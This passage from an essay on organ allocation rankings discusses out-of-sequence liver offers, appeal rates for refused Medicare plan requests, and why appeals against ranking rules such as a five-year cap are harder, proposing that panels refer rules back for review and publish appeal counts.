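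Publishing a ranking also doesn't guarantee that organs are offered in that order. The medical news site ConsultantLive reports on a study in which American procurement organisations offered livers out of sequence at rates ranging from 3.5% to 40.2%. Some of these decisions may save livers that would otherwise go to waste, but an audit of the ranking's weights alone would not detect such decisions.

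Appeals can change individual decisions, though few people use them. The health research group KFF found that when private Medicare plans refused requests for care in 2023, patients and doctors appealed only about 12% of the refusals. More than 80% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. People probably appealed the strongest cases, so the other refusals weren't necessarily wrong, but many people with a good case may not have appealed.

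Appeals over organs are more difficult because moving one patient up the list moves others down, and those patients aren't there to argue. Someone who can show that a blood test was wrong has a good case for a new score, but someone who objects to the five-year cap is challenging a rule that affects everybody. If a panel made an exception for that person, the cap would still apply to equally ill patients who hadn't appealed. The panel would do more good if it could send the rule back for review and published the number of appeals by age and diagnosis. A run of complaints from liver cancer patients, for example, could have revealed the fault in their score sooner.
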